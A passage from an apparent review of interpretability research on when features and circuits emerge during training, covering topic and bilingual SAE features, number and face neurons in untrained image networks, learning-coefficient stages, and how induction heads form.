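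Researchers searching checkpoints for syntactic units may find a dictionary that contains a feature for plural nouns and none for singular ones. The model may still have finished learning the distinction, because a model with a privative representation can distinguish singular from plural without a strong singular feature.

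## Semantic units

A word's spelling often reflects its grammar, as with the "-s" at the end of most English plurals, but usually not its meaning. Nothing in the spelling of "cat", "horse" and "salmon" shows that all three are animals, so a model that starts with unrelated random vectors for them can learn this only from the texts in which they occur.

Researchers apply the word "semantic" to features of very different kinds. They differ most in what their inputs have in common before training:

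| Kind of feature | Example of what it is active on | What these inputs share in a random network |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "dark" | The same embedding |
| A class of words | "cat", "horse", "salmon" | Nothing |
| A topic | Passages about chemistry | Some of their words |
| A concept across words or languages | "dark" and the Japanese "dāku" | Nothing |

### Why only the first kind comes free

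A feature for one word needs no training, because the word has the same vector each time it occurs. A random network also contains directions that pick out small classes of words. If n tokens have random embeddings in d dimensions, each has a cosine of about 1/√n with the sum of their vectors, while the cosines of all other tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For ten animal words in 512 dimensions, these values are 0.32 and 0.04, so the direction of the sum separates the animal words from the rest of the vocabulary almost perfectly.

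But the same method works for any ten tokens, so only someone who already has a list of animals can find the animal direction. Even a list doesn't help much for a class of 1,000 words, because the cosine falls to 0.03 and can't be distinguished from the scatter.

The simplest possible language model shows where the missing list comes from. Let the score of token y after token x be the dot product of a readout row u_y and an embedding e_x. Gradient descent then moves e_x in the direction

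Σ_y [q(y|x) − p(y|x)] u_y

where q(y|x) is how often y really follows x and p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives it. At the start, p is nearly the same for every x. If "cat" and "dog" have similar followers, their embeddings therefore move in nearly the same direction, although the two vectors were unrelated before. The missing list therefore comes from q, the record of how words occur together in English.

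Topics are an intermediate case. Two passages about chemistry probably both contain "acid", and attention in a random network averages the vectors of earlier tokens, so the passages' hidden states may be slightly similar before any training. A third passage that discusses chemistry using different words doesn't share this similarity.

The general exception is similarity already in the input, which a random layer preserves much as it preserves sparse structure. If two inputs to a wide layer with random Gaussian weights and a ReLU have cosine ρ, their outputs have a cosine of

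[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

After the layer, the similarity is 0.32 for inputs with ρ = 0, 0.61 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.91 for ρ = 0.9, so pairs that were more similar before the layer are still more similar after it. A random layer that receives trained embeddings can therefore have a feature for animals, but the grouping comes from the embeddings. The difference in similarity between the pairs with ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.5 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.29 after one random layer and 0.19 after two, unless a residual stream carries the input past the layer. Images also differ in how similar their pixels are, which is why image networks are the hardest case.

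### Topic features in Pythia

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for topic features at different points in Pythia's training, in different layers and in models of different sizes. They used 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from physics to law, and kept the hidden state at the last token of each question. The procedure had four steps:

1. They fitted an SAE with 512 features to the hidden states of the fully trained Pythia-12B. Only one feature could be active for each question.
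2. A language model described each feature from ten questions that activated it, then checked the description on five more such questions and five that did not activate it. Features with an F1 score above 0.9 stayed in the study.
3. A feature counted towards a subject if its description resembled the subject's name, with a cosine of at least 0.3 between their sentence embeddings.
4. They applied the same SAE to hidden states from earlier checkpoints and counted the features that became active.

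Fewer than 3 percent of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, rose by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and passed 99 percent by the end of training. On this measure, most topic features appear between 3 and 28 percent of the way through training, later than most of the crosscoder features in Pythia's middle layers.

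Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the count may have fallen between steps 20,000 and 30,000 because the model was reorganizing its features. If so, the count measures something other than whether a topic feature exists. The SAE contains only the feature directions of the final checkpoint, and other studies of Pythia found that a feature's direction keeps changing long after its meaning has settled. A topic feature at step 10,000 could therefore have a different direction and go uncounted. The dates are better read as the time by which features reached their final directions.

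The study also divides subjects into early and late ones. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active features from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the early subjects benefit from how common numerical, symbolic and formal language is in the training text. Their published lists allow a simpler explanation. One feature, "Logical and Mathematical Concepts", matches all five early subjects and none of the four late ones, so it could produce the whole division if it alone were active at the start.

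Such overlaps are common because the matching is loose. The three features that count as history are "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", none of which is specifically about history. The check on the descriptions is also weak. With ten questions, a feature passes if the judge makes no mistakes or if its only mistake is accepting one inactive question. A vague description that lets the judge answer correctly 80 percent of the time would pass in about a quarter of cases.

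The threshold for model size was even sharper. Fewer than 5 percent of the features were active in models below 200 million parameters, compared with about 95 percent at 410 million. Sawmya and colleagues interpret this threshold as the capacity a model needs to store such concepts. To compare models, however, they had to rotate each model's activations into the space of the 12-billion-parameter model. The rotation matched the relations between individual questions poorly for the smallest models, and it also improved sharply from 410 million parameters on. A 160-million-parameter model could therefore have topic features that the rotation failed to align.

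Most topic features were active in the first three blocks of Pythia-12B, barely active in the middle, and active again in the last. The model is unlikely to have identified a question's topic by the first block, where the hidden state still mostly reflects the question's last token. Some of these features therefore probably respond to particular tokens as well as to topics.

### From noise to shared meanings

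A bilingual model shows more clearly how meaning separates from words. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained mostly on English and Japanese text. They fitted a separate SAE to the middle layer at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240 (the end of training). Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 32 active per token. Because each checkpoint has its own SAE, the method does not require features to keep the same directions during training.

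For each feature, they collected up to 50 texts that activated it most. A feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of the text was in that language, and as mixed otherwise. They also sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand into token-level features, features for one meaning, features for related meanings, and uninterpretable ones.

Early in training, most features were mixed, but only because they were active on fragments with no apparent connection. One feature at step 100 responded to parts of "10th Earl of Scarbrough", to "pollution" and to a Japanese phrase about a noblewoman. By step 10,000, about 1 percent of the way through training, many features had become specific to one token in one language, such as "known" in phrases like "also known as", or the Japanese word for equipment.

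Mixed features became more common again towards the end, and they now had recognizable meanings. One was active on "dark matter", on the title "Darkened Skye" and on the Japanese for "dark fantasy". Another responded to the color, smell or state of a substance in both languages, and a third to passages that define a term. Some token-level features remained, including one for "mile" in the final dictionary.

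Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learns each language separately before it connects them, and single tokens before concepts. The order is plausible but not strict. At step 10,000, the model already had a Japanese feature for people's birth and upbringing, which covers many different words. In the multilingual model BLOOM, a feature for relative pronouns spanned several languages at the earliest checkpoint examined for it.

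The mixed category is also a crude measure of shared meaning. It includes the early noise, and it would include a feature for a number or Latin abbreviation that is the same token in both languages. These cases can be separated only by sorting features by hand, and with 100 features sorted, a share near one half is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

The near absence of token-level features at the start is more puzzling, because studies of Pythia found many in untrained networks. Inaba and colleagues did not examine step 0, so the first 10 steps may already have disturbed those features. Pythia's initialization features weaken suddenly near step 128, which would fit the result at step 100. Inaba and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, relative to the model, than the ones that found single-word features in random Pythia models, and these could have merged several words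 into one feature. Fitting the same SAE to the untrained bilingual model would show whether early training disturbed the features.

### Number neurons in untrained image networks

The main challenge to the idea that meaning requires training comes from convolutional networks, which process images. Each layer applies a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, at every position in the image. A neuron here is the output of one filter at one position. Later layers apply their filters to the outputs of earlier layers, so their neurons respond to larger parts of the image.

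In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, an image-classification network, and tested it on pictures of 1 to 30 dots. Some neurons responded most strongly to one particular number of dots. The same group then found such neurons in AlexNet with newly drawn random weights. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), these neurons' responses were enough to judge which of two images had more dots, even when the image with fewer dots had larger dots or a greater total area.

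The group traces the tuning to neurons in earlier layers whose response only rises or only falls with the number of dots. Suppose one neuron's response to 1 through 9 dots is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, and another's is 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A later neuron that happens to add the two gets 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, so it responds most strongly to five dots.

The rising and falling neurons can easily arise by chance, because more dots usually mean more edges, even when the total area is constant. If n equal round dots have a total area of A, their outlines have a total length of 2√(πAn), so four times as many dots have twice as much edge. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that the preferred numbers in an untrained network clustered at the two extremes of the range, as expected if many of the neurons simply rise or fall. After training on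 object recognition, the preferred numbers were spread more evenly.

Zhang and Wu (2020) argue in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that the number neurons are a statistical artifact. They examined a test from earlier work that used three sets of dot images with different controls for size, spacing and shape. A neuron counted as selective for number if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between sets. With seven images per combination of number and set, 9.6 percent of neurons passed in a network trained on object recognition and 12.8 percent passed in a random one. The trained network's share fell to about 2 percent with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. The random network's share also fell to almost zero.

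Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images compared with the 37,632 neurons, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If the neurons' responses had nothing to do with number, only about 1 percent would pass the first half of the test on average, because the threshold was p < 0.01. More images would also make a real effect of number easier to detect. The share must have fallen because of the second half of the test. With enough images, the analysis detects that the neurons also respond to size, spacing or shape, so they were sensitive to something that varies with number rather than to number itself.

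For comparison, Zhang and Wu trained the same kind of network to name the number of dots. After training, 68.4 percent of its neurons passed, and about 60 percent still passed with 100 images per combination. Even this network had not learned number in a fully general way. When dot sizes varied by 50 percent more than in training, its accuracy fell as the number of dots rose, from 95 percent for one dot to 36 percent for thirty.

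### Face neurons in untrained image networks

The evidence for face neurons is much stronger. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song et al., 2021) tested 100 copies of AlexNet with different random weights. It used 200 images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A neuron counted as a face neuron if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of the other categories (p < 0.001 for every comparison).

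On average, 250 of the 43,264 neurons in the last convolutional layer met this standard, compared with at most 22 expected by chance. These neurons also responded more strongly to faces than to other objects in four collections of new images, and less strongly to upside-down faces and to images that kept the texture of a face but not its layout. Face neurons were almost absent from the first layer (0.008 percent) and most common in the fifth (0.58 percent), where each neuron receives input from enough of the image to respond to a whole face. A simple classifier could distinguish faces from other objects about as well with only the face neurons as with all the neurons in the layer.

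So the selectivity is real and generalizes to new faces, but this does not show that a random network represents what a face is. Photographs of faces are unusually alike, with two dark patches above a third inside a lighter oval. A random network preserves much of this similarity, so the responses to faces form a cluster. Each neuron applies its own random weights to these responses, and among tens of thousands of neurons, some will happen to respond more strongly to faces than to other kinds of images.

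If this is right, random networks should have neurons only for categories whose members look alike. Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 categories of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found selective neurons for 39. They also measured how tightly each category clusters:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the typical distance between an image's response and the center of its own category, and b is the distance between the centers of different categories. The measure correlated at 0.585 with the number of neurons selective for a category, and no category that scored below 0.036 had any. The gazania, a flower that looks like a bright disk with rays, was among the categories that had selective neurons. In one analysis, 772 neurons were selective for horns, 465 for faces and 7 for hands, a ranking that the categories' shapes could explain but their meanings hardly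 could.

*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, by the same group, extended the approach to other objects, such as monitors and beds. Matching the images for brightness, contrast and size removes some simple cues but cannot remove the layout that beds have in common.

### What training does with these neurons

Training could still build on the neurons that random weights provide, as the selection view predicts. Baek and colleagues trained their networks on three versions of ImageNet, and the number of face neurons fell in every case. When they added a labeled category of faces, the number fell from 4,267 to 3,585, but the remaining face neurons became more selective and the network detected faces better. When they removed recognizable faces, the number fell to 2,452, and selectivity and detection both got worse. Training on the ordinary version, which contains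 faces but no label for them, also reduced selectivity.

They take this to mean that training sharpens the strong face neurons and prunes the weak ones. But totals and averages don't show whether the face neurons after training are the same ones as before.

Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, followed individual neurons in a network with four layers named after areas of the brain. The network had already learned to recognize objects, so it did not start from random weights, but it had not been trained on number. They then trained it to name the number of dots, from 1 to 9. The table shows what happened to the neurons that were already selective for a number before this training. The last column is calculated from the others.

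| Layer | Kept their number | Switched to another | Lost their selectivity | Kept, among those still selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.5% | 19% | 66% | 43% |
| Second | 17.2% | 27% | 56% | 39% |
| Third | 6.1% | 23% | 71% | 21% |
| Last | 2.9% | 17% | 80% | 15% |

If training assigned preferred numbers to neurons at random, about 11 percent of the neurons that stayed selective would keep the same number. The actual share is well above this in the first two layers and barely above it in the last. Training thus preserved some of the original tuning in the early layers, where neurons respond to simple features, and almost none in the last layer, where the network forms its answer.

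When Mistry and colleagues removed the last layer's surviving number neurons, accuracy stayed at 99.7 percent. When they kept only these neurons, accuracy fell to 25 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. In this network, the number neurons that existed before training were not necessary for the later ability and did not form its basis.

Networks may not represent number in single neurons. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, replaced the dots with computer-generated pictures of everyday objects and used 16,000 test images. Only 0.05 percent of the neurons in a network trained on number passed the selectivity test, compared with 0.39 percent in a network trained on objects. Yet the number-trained network could name the number far better than chance, while the object-trained network could not.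 Truong (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also finds that number neurons are not critical to how a whole layer represents number. Counting selective neurons can therefore overstate what an untrained network represents and understate what a trained one does.

### Features that change their meaning

Some units stay at the same position in the network while what they respond to changes during training. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) modifies CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to map matching images and captions to similar vectors. It expands their shared output to 55,296 numbers and sets negative values to zero, which makes most of the numbers zero for any given input. Each number then works as a feature without an SAE. Its index stays fixed throughout training, so any change in what it responds to comes from the model rather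 than from a separate dictionary.

To see what a feature meant, the researchers looked up the words and images that activated it most at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of training. Feature 40397 responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another shifted from eye makeup to conjunctivitis, and a third from soccer players in general to Lionel Messi. A fourth began with red fruits and assorted creatures, narrowed to rose hips, and finally responded to the dog rose, including its hips.

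Most of these changes are between things that can look alike, such as a goatee and a photograph of Beckham, or eye makeup and an inflamed eye. The dog rose is an exception, because its pale flowers look nothing like its red fruit. A model can learn from captions that the two belong to the same plant, but not from their shapes and colors alone. Qin and colleagues chose these examples by hand and do not report how many features change their meaning. They also do not establish whether the changes come from new knowledge or from noise.

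Most CLIP features already responded to both words and images at 1 percent of training, whereas meanings shared between English and Japanese became common in the bilingual model only late in training. The training objectives probably explain much of this difference. CLIP's objective directly rewards giving a picture and its caption the same vector. Next-word prediction rewards linking "dark" and "dāku" only indirectly, when something learned in one language helps the model predict text in the other.

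### Separating appearance from meaning

A neuron selective for an image statistic responds to inputs that already resemble each other, while a semantic unit groups dissimilar inputs because of something the model has learned about them. For example, Sparse CLIP has a feature for "British" that is active on banknotes, buildings, food and the names of cities. These share no arrangement of pixels, so random filters could pick them out only by an unlikely coincidence.

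This suggests a test for any proposed semantic unit in an image network. To test for a "British" neuron, for example, researchers could select candidates using British and foreign banknotes and buildings, matched for appearance, and then test those candidates on British and foreign food. A neuron that responds only to some visual detail of the banknotes should not prefer the British dishes. Researchers should add images until the result is stable, since the number neurons failed when more images were used. They should also run the test on many random networks to measure how often candidates pass by chance. If candidates in random networks pass as often as those in trained ones, the category was too easy to recognize from appearance alone.

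An experiment on text could completely separate features for single words from features for classes of words. Researchers would swap words from different classes throughout a corpus, so that every "cat" becomes "seven" and vice versa. They would then train one model on the original text and one on the altered text, starting from the same random weights. A feature for the single word "cat" can exist in both models from step 0. A feature for animals should include "cat" in the first model and "seven" in the second, and the first checkpoint with this difference would show when the class had started to form.

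## What the order of emergence says about the learned algorithm

One unit can appear before another for at least three reasons, so the order alone may not show how the trained network works. Induction heads need previous-token heads, which usually form first, so the order in this case seems to match the structure of the circuit. But the different reasons often produce the same order, and telling them apart usually requires changing the training.

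### Three reasons for one unit to come first

A later unit may use an earlier one as a component. If so, blocking the earlier unit should delay or prevent the later one, and supplying the earlier unit from the start should make the later one emerge sooner.

Units may instead appear in order of how much they lower the loss. Suppose one pattern occurs at 10 percent of positions and learning it lowers the loss by 2 at each of them, while another occurs at 1 percent and learning it lowers the loss by 5. The average reductions are 0.2 and 0.05 per token, so the unit for the common pattern should appear first. Making the rare pattern ten times as common would raise its average reduction to 0.5 and should reverse the order, even if the two units are unrelated.

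Finally, simple units may form before complex ones because fewer weights have to change together. If so, a unit should form later when its task is made harder, even if it still lowers the loss by the same amount.

| Reason for the order | If training cannot form the earlier unit | If the later unit's pattern becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The later unit is delayed or fails to form | The later unit may form sooner, but still after the earlier one |
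| Loss | The later unit still forms | The order can reverse |
| Complexity | The later unit still forms | The order stays the same |

A regular order is compatible with all three explanations. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reach fixed levels of accuracy on a set of tasks. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.81, and tasks that combine simpler ones mostly emerged after their components. Dependence predicts this, but combined tasks are also more complex than their components and probably rarer in text. The paper also measures skills from the models' output, so the order doesn't show which internal units the models used.

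Higher layers can develop before the lower layers they depend on. Kendiukhov describes research on how models learn new facts, in which the middle and deeper layers became able to extract information about a subject before the lower layers enriched their representations of it.

### The local learning coefficient

To test whether simple solutions come first, researchers need a measure of complexity that doesn't rely on someone's description of a unit. One candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, the LLC is

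λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε → 0

For a single weight w with loss w², halving ε shrinks the range of acceptable values by a factor of √2, so the LLC is 0.5. With loss w⁴, which is flatter near zero, it is 0.25. A second weight that affects the loss in the same way as the first doubles the LLC, while a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A low LLC therefore means the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much, and such a loss surface is called degenerate.

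Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout training. They started from the weights w* at a checkpoint, let them wander nearby under random noise and a pull towards low loss, and calculated

λ̂ = nβ [average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*]

where n is the number of samples and β controls how strongly the loss restricts the wandering. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. A later study by the same research group accordingly trusts the ranking of the estimates more than their values.

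The reason to look for stages in the LLC comes from Bayesian statistics. As the number of data points n grows, the most probable region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nℓ + λ ln n

where ℓ is its loss. Suppose one solution has an LLC that is higher by 10 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 9,100, after which the more accurate one takes over. Learning should therefore jump from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, with a steady LLC between jumps.

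Hoogland and colleagues treat plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the boundaries between stages of training. They present this as an analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

### Stages in a small language model

Their language model had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. The plateaus divided training into five stages, and separate measurements showed what changed in each:

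| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model uses position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

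At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to bigram frequencies. During LM2, deleting the position embeddings began to raise the loss, so the model had started to use them. Training runs with other seeds had similar stages.

The sequence fits all three explanations. Bigrams are common and can be predicted without attention, while an induction head is more complex and uses a previous-token head. Hoogland and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between the local learning coefficient (LLC) and the changes inside the model.

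The stages also overlap. The heads that would form the induction circuit began to compose during LM2, meaning that heads in later layers started reading from the same residual stream directions that heads in earlier layers wrote to. This happened before any measurable change in attention patterns or output, so dating the heads by their attention would miss the beginning of the circuit.

The LLC fell during LM3, while previous-token heads were developing, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know why. In a second transformer, trained to infer linear functions from examples, the LLC fell over two long stages between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Many of that model's normalization weights went to zero as the LLC fell, which may explain part of the decrease. The Bayesian argument for jumps towards greater complexity does not account for these decreases in complexity.

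### How the heads in that model became different

The LLC of a whole model can hide opposite changes in its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates it for one head at a time, varying that head's weights and keeping all other weights fixed. Its method can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, to estimate how much a head has learned about it.

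The curves for the 16 heads were similar at first and then diverged. Automatic clustering of the curves matched the types Wang and colleagues had assigned based on the heads' behavior: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. Multigram heads help predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams had a higher LLC, while induction heads had a low one. This fits poorly with the idea that simple units form first, because the model learned many common sequences before it formed induction heads. An induction head implements a simple rule, but it depends on another layer, and the LLC of a single head doesn't measure the difficulty of coordinating the two. Complexity ratings also correlated only weakly with peak times in Pythia's features. Together, these results suggest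 that one can infer little about complexity from order unless one specifies what has to be simple.

The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC with the loss measured on ordinary text, but one had a higher LLC with the loss measured on code. Removing that head mainly hurt predictions involving punctuation and other code-like patterns, which supports the measurement.

Wang and colleagues also found a circuit that nobody had described before. They expected coordination between layers to displace some of the simpler sequences that heads had memorized on their own. To test this, they measured each head's LLC on predictions from a one-layer model, which can represent only simple multigrams. From about LM3 on, this measure fell for the first-layer multigram heads, even though removing these heads still hurt multigram prediction.

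One second-layer head, for example, specializes in closing brackets. At step 8,500, one first-layer head mainly handled other sequences, but by the end of training, removing it also hurt bracket matching. Wang and colleagues then removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution from only the bracket head's input. This raised the loss on nested brackets, an effect that appeared at the stage when the researchers expected the heads to change roles. By the end of training, the effect on brackets without nesting was small.

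The first-layer heads had thus begun to lose some simple multigrams and to pass information to the second layer instead. Some of these multigrams moved from the first layer to the second between steps 8,500 and 50,000, so more happened in LM5 than the original measurements suggested. This also makes it harder to infer dependence from order. The first-layer heads appeared first and later became parts of a circuit, but they initially had a different function.

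### Supplying one part of the induction circuit

A more direct test of dependence is to give a network the earlier part and see whether the later part forms faster. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) did this with small two-layer transformers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by one of the characters again, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed between inputs, so memorizing them didn't help.

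Normally the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply as induction heads formed. A simple calculation shows how such a plateau can arise when several parts have to work together. Suppose a network's output is the product abc of three weights and should equal 1. With loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

(1 − abc)bc

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Each part would form quickly if the others were ready, but when all three start small, they slow each other down.

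Singh and colleagues tested this by clamping, which means replacing some of the network's activations with the correct ones from the first step of training onwards. They used a network with only one active head in its second layer:

| What the network received | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Sharp drop after a plateau, lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Perfect attention to the previous token | Similar drop |
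| The complete output of a previous-token head | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The copying step | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Everything except the copying step | Smooth decline with no plateau |

An induction head needs information about the previous token to find the right label. But supplying perfect previous-token attention hardly changed the shape of the drop in loss, so slow formation of that attention pattern cannot explain the shape. Singh and colleagues conclude that three processes interact: forming the previous-token output, matching it to the current character, and copying the label.

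Changing the data confirmed that these processes can be delayed separately. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the matching, while adding more labels slowed only the copying. In the complete network, either change just made the induction heads appear later, so when they appeared would not by itself show what caused the delay.

The order in which the induction heads emerged was also hard to interpret. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head at a time, always from the same initial weights, the fastest head was also the first to emerge in the full network. But the second to emerge there was the third slowest when trained alone. Its early emergence may have depended on the first head.

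### Changing how much a pattern counts

If order depends on how much each unit lowers the loss, changing the importance of a pattern in training should change when the unit that handles it emerges. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning*, using the same two-layer architecture as Hoogland and colleagues. They estimated which tokens in the training text most influenced the induction circuit. Most of these tokens completed a pair that had already occurred. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting.

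With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed sooner and became stronger. Models trained normally usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

Previous-token heads responded in much the same way. If they formed only because they were useful on their own, removing the reward for induction should have left them largely intact. Their development therefore seems to have depended partly on the induction circuit, even though they appear before the rest of it. However, the selected tokens may include some that previous-token heads help predict without induction, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the circuit.

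### Earlier units that get in the way

An earlier unit can also delay a later one that doesn't use it. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a two-layer transformer that could predict the second token of a pair either by induction or from memory. Memorized pairs formed first and solved most of the common cases, which left induction with less to gain. They proved that the gradient for the induction circuit then shrinks by a factor of approximately

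r + (1 − r)v

where r is how often the model has to complete a pair that is too rare to memorize, and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so the induction circuit receives about a fifth of the gradient it would have received without the memorized pairs.

The two solutions are separate. When Musat and colleagues kept only the parts for induction, the model could still use pairs from the context, and when they kept only the memorized associations, it could still recall common pairs. The memorized associations emerge before induction, which resembles the order Hoogland and colleagues found, with bigrams before induction heads. In this simplified setting, the early unit contributes nothing to the later one and slows it down.

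### Competing induction circuits

Several circuits may fit the same order of parts. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can form an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. All three circuits use a previous-token head followed by an induction head.

To find out what determines the winner, Musat and colleagues trained such models on a task that only induction could solve. They let training change only seven numbers, each the strength of one possible part. Two matching steps started at random strengths between 0 and 0.6, and everything else started at zero. After training, they tested each circuit on its own and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

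Across several thousand runs, the initial strengths largely determined which circuit won, but not in the obvious way:

| Winning circuit | Initial strengths that favored it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | A strong match between layers 2 and 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | A stronger match between layers 1 and 2, which this circuit does not use |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Strong matches both between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 2 and 3 |

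Musat and colleagues explain the last case by competition. A strong match between layers 2 and 3 holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which gives the circuit in layers 1 and 2 a better chance. A part can therefore influence which algorithm the model learns without belonging to that algorithm.

Musat and colleagues also plot the whole of training for 12 random seeds. In each plot, the parts that grow together show which circuit is winning. They say these plots appear to support their explanation, but do not report how many of the 12 runs each circuit won. The larger experiment is better evidence that the winner varies with the starting point, although it varied only two of the strengths and restricted training to the seven chosen directions.

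### Solutions that training abandons

Units that form early in training may also disappear from the algorithm. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Given the unsorted list and the part sorted so far, the model had to predict the next number. It attended to numbers slightly larger than the current one and copied the number with the most attention.

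At first, both heads copied numbers from overlapping ranges. Later, each head copied numbers from its own ranges. When neighboring numbers in the sorted lists were 4.7 apart on average, this division lasted until the end of training.

Urdshals and Urdshals also trained the model on lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2. The heads again divided the numbers between them, but one head's ranges kept shrinking. Eventually the other head copied numbers from the whole range, and the shrinking head began to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to, a behavior Urdshals and Urdshals call copy suppression. Removing the suppressing head at the end of training left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly.

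Midway through this training run, the model sorted by dividing the numbers between two heads. Its final algorithm was different, so looking only at the middle of the run would give a wrong picture of it. The LLC fell when the heads divided the numbers and kept falling as one of them stopped handling its ranges, so the later solutions were simpler by this measure.

A model that had learned to divide the numbers switched to copy suppression when Urdshals and Urdshals trained it further on the closely spaced lists, but a model that had learned copy suppression kept using it when they trained it on the original lists. Two models can therefore finish training on the same data with different algorithms because of what they learned before.

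### An early reversal in Pythia

Something similar happens in language models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia on unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. A fully trained model nearly always gives this name a higher score than the repeated one. Early in training, however, accuracy fell below chance. In Pythia-160M it was 32 percent at step 2,000, even though the model was getting better at predicting text in general.

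Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a set of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing these heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name increased the correct name's advantage in all four models they tested. When they changed only the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads raised the new name's score, which shows that they were copying a particular name and not just favoring repetition.

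In the fully trained Pythia-160M, another head lowers the score of the repeated name. At step 2,000, this head gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the second mention of that name and had almost no suppressing effect. Dahiya and Blondin copied the trained weights of this head, or of the corresponding head in a larger model, into the early checkpoint. This recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that full training produced in the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Much of the rest of the network could therefore already work with the suppressing head before training had formed it.

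Information at the second "John" was harmful early in training but essential later, so an experiment on the final model alone would misrepresent the early one. At step 2,000, replacing the hidden state at this position with random noise improved the average score difference between the right and wrong names from −0.75 to +0.17. In the fully trained model, the same change reduced it from +3.79 to −0.34.

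The dip below chance also occurred in nine further runs of Pythia-160M with different seeds, initial weights or data order, where minimum accuracy averaged 28 percent. These may include the PolyPythias runs that turned out to have the same initial weights and data order as the original, in which case the nine runs are less independent than they seem.

### What order can support

The order in which units emerge can rule out some dependencies between them. If one unit works at a checkpoint where another is absent, it cannot depend on the missing unit at that checkpoint. In the list-sorting model, for example, copying cannot require copy suppression, because the model could already sort lists before suppression appeared. This does not show whether suppression depends on copying. It also applies only to what the units do at that checkpoint, because a unit's function can change later, as the first-layer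 multigram heads show.

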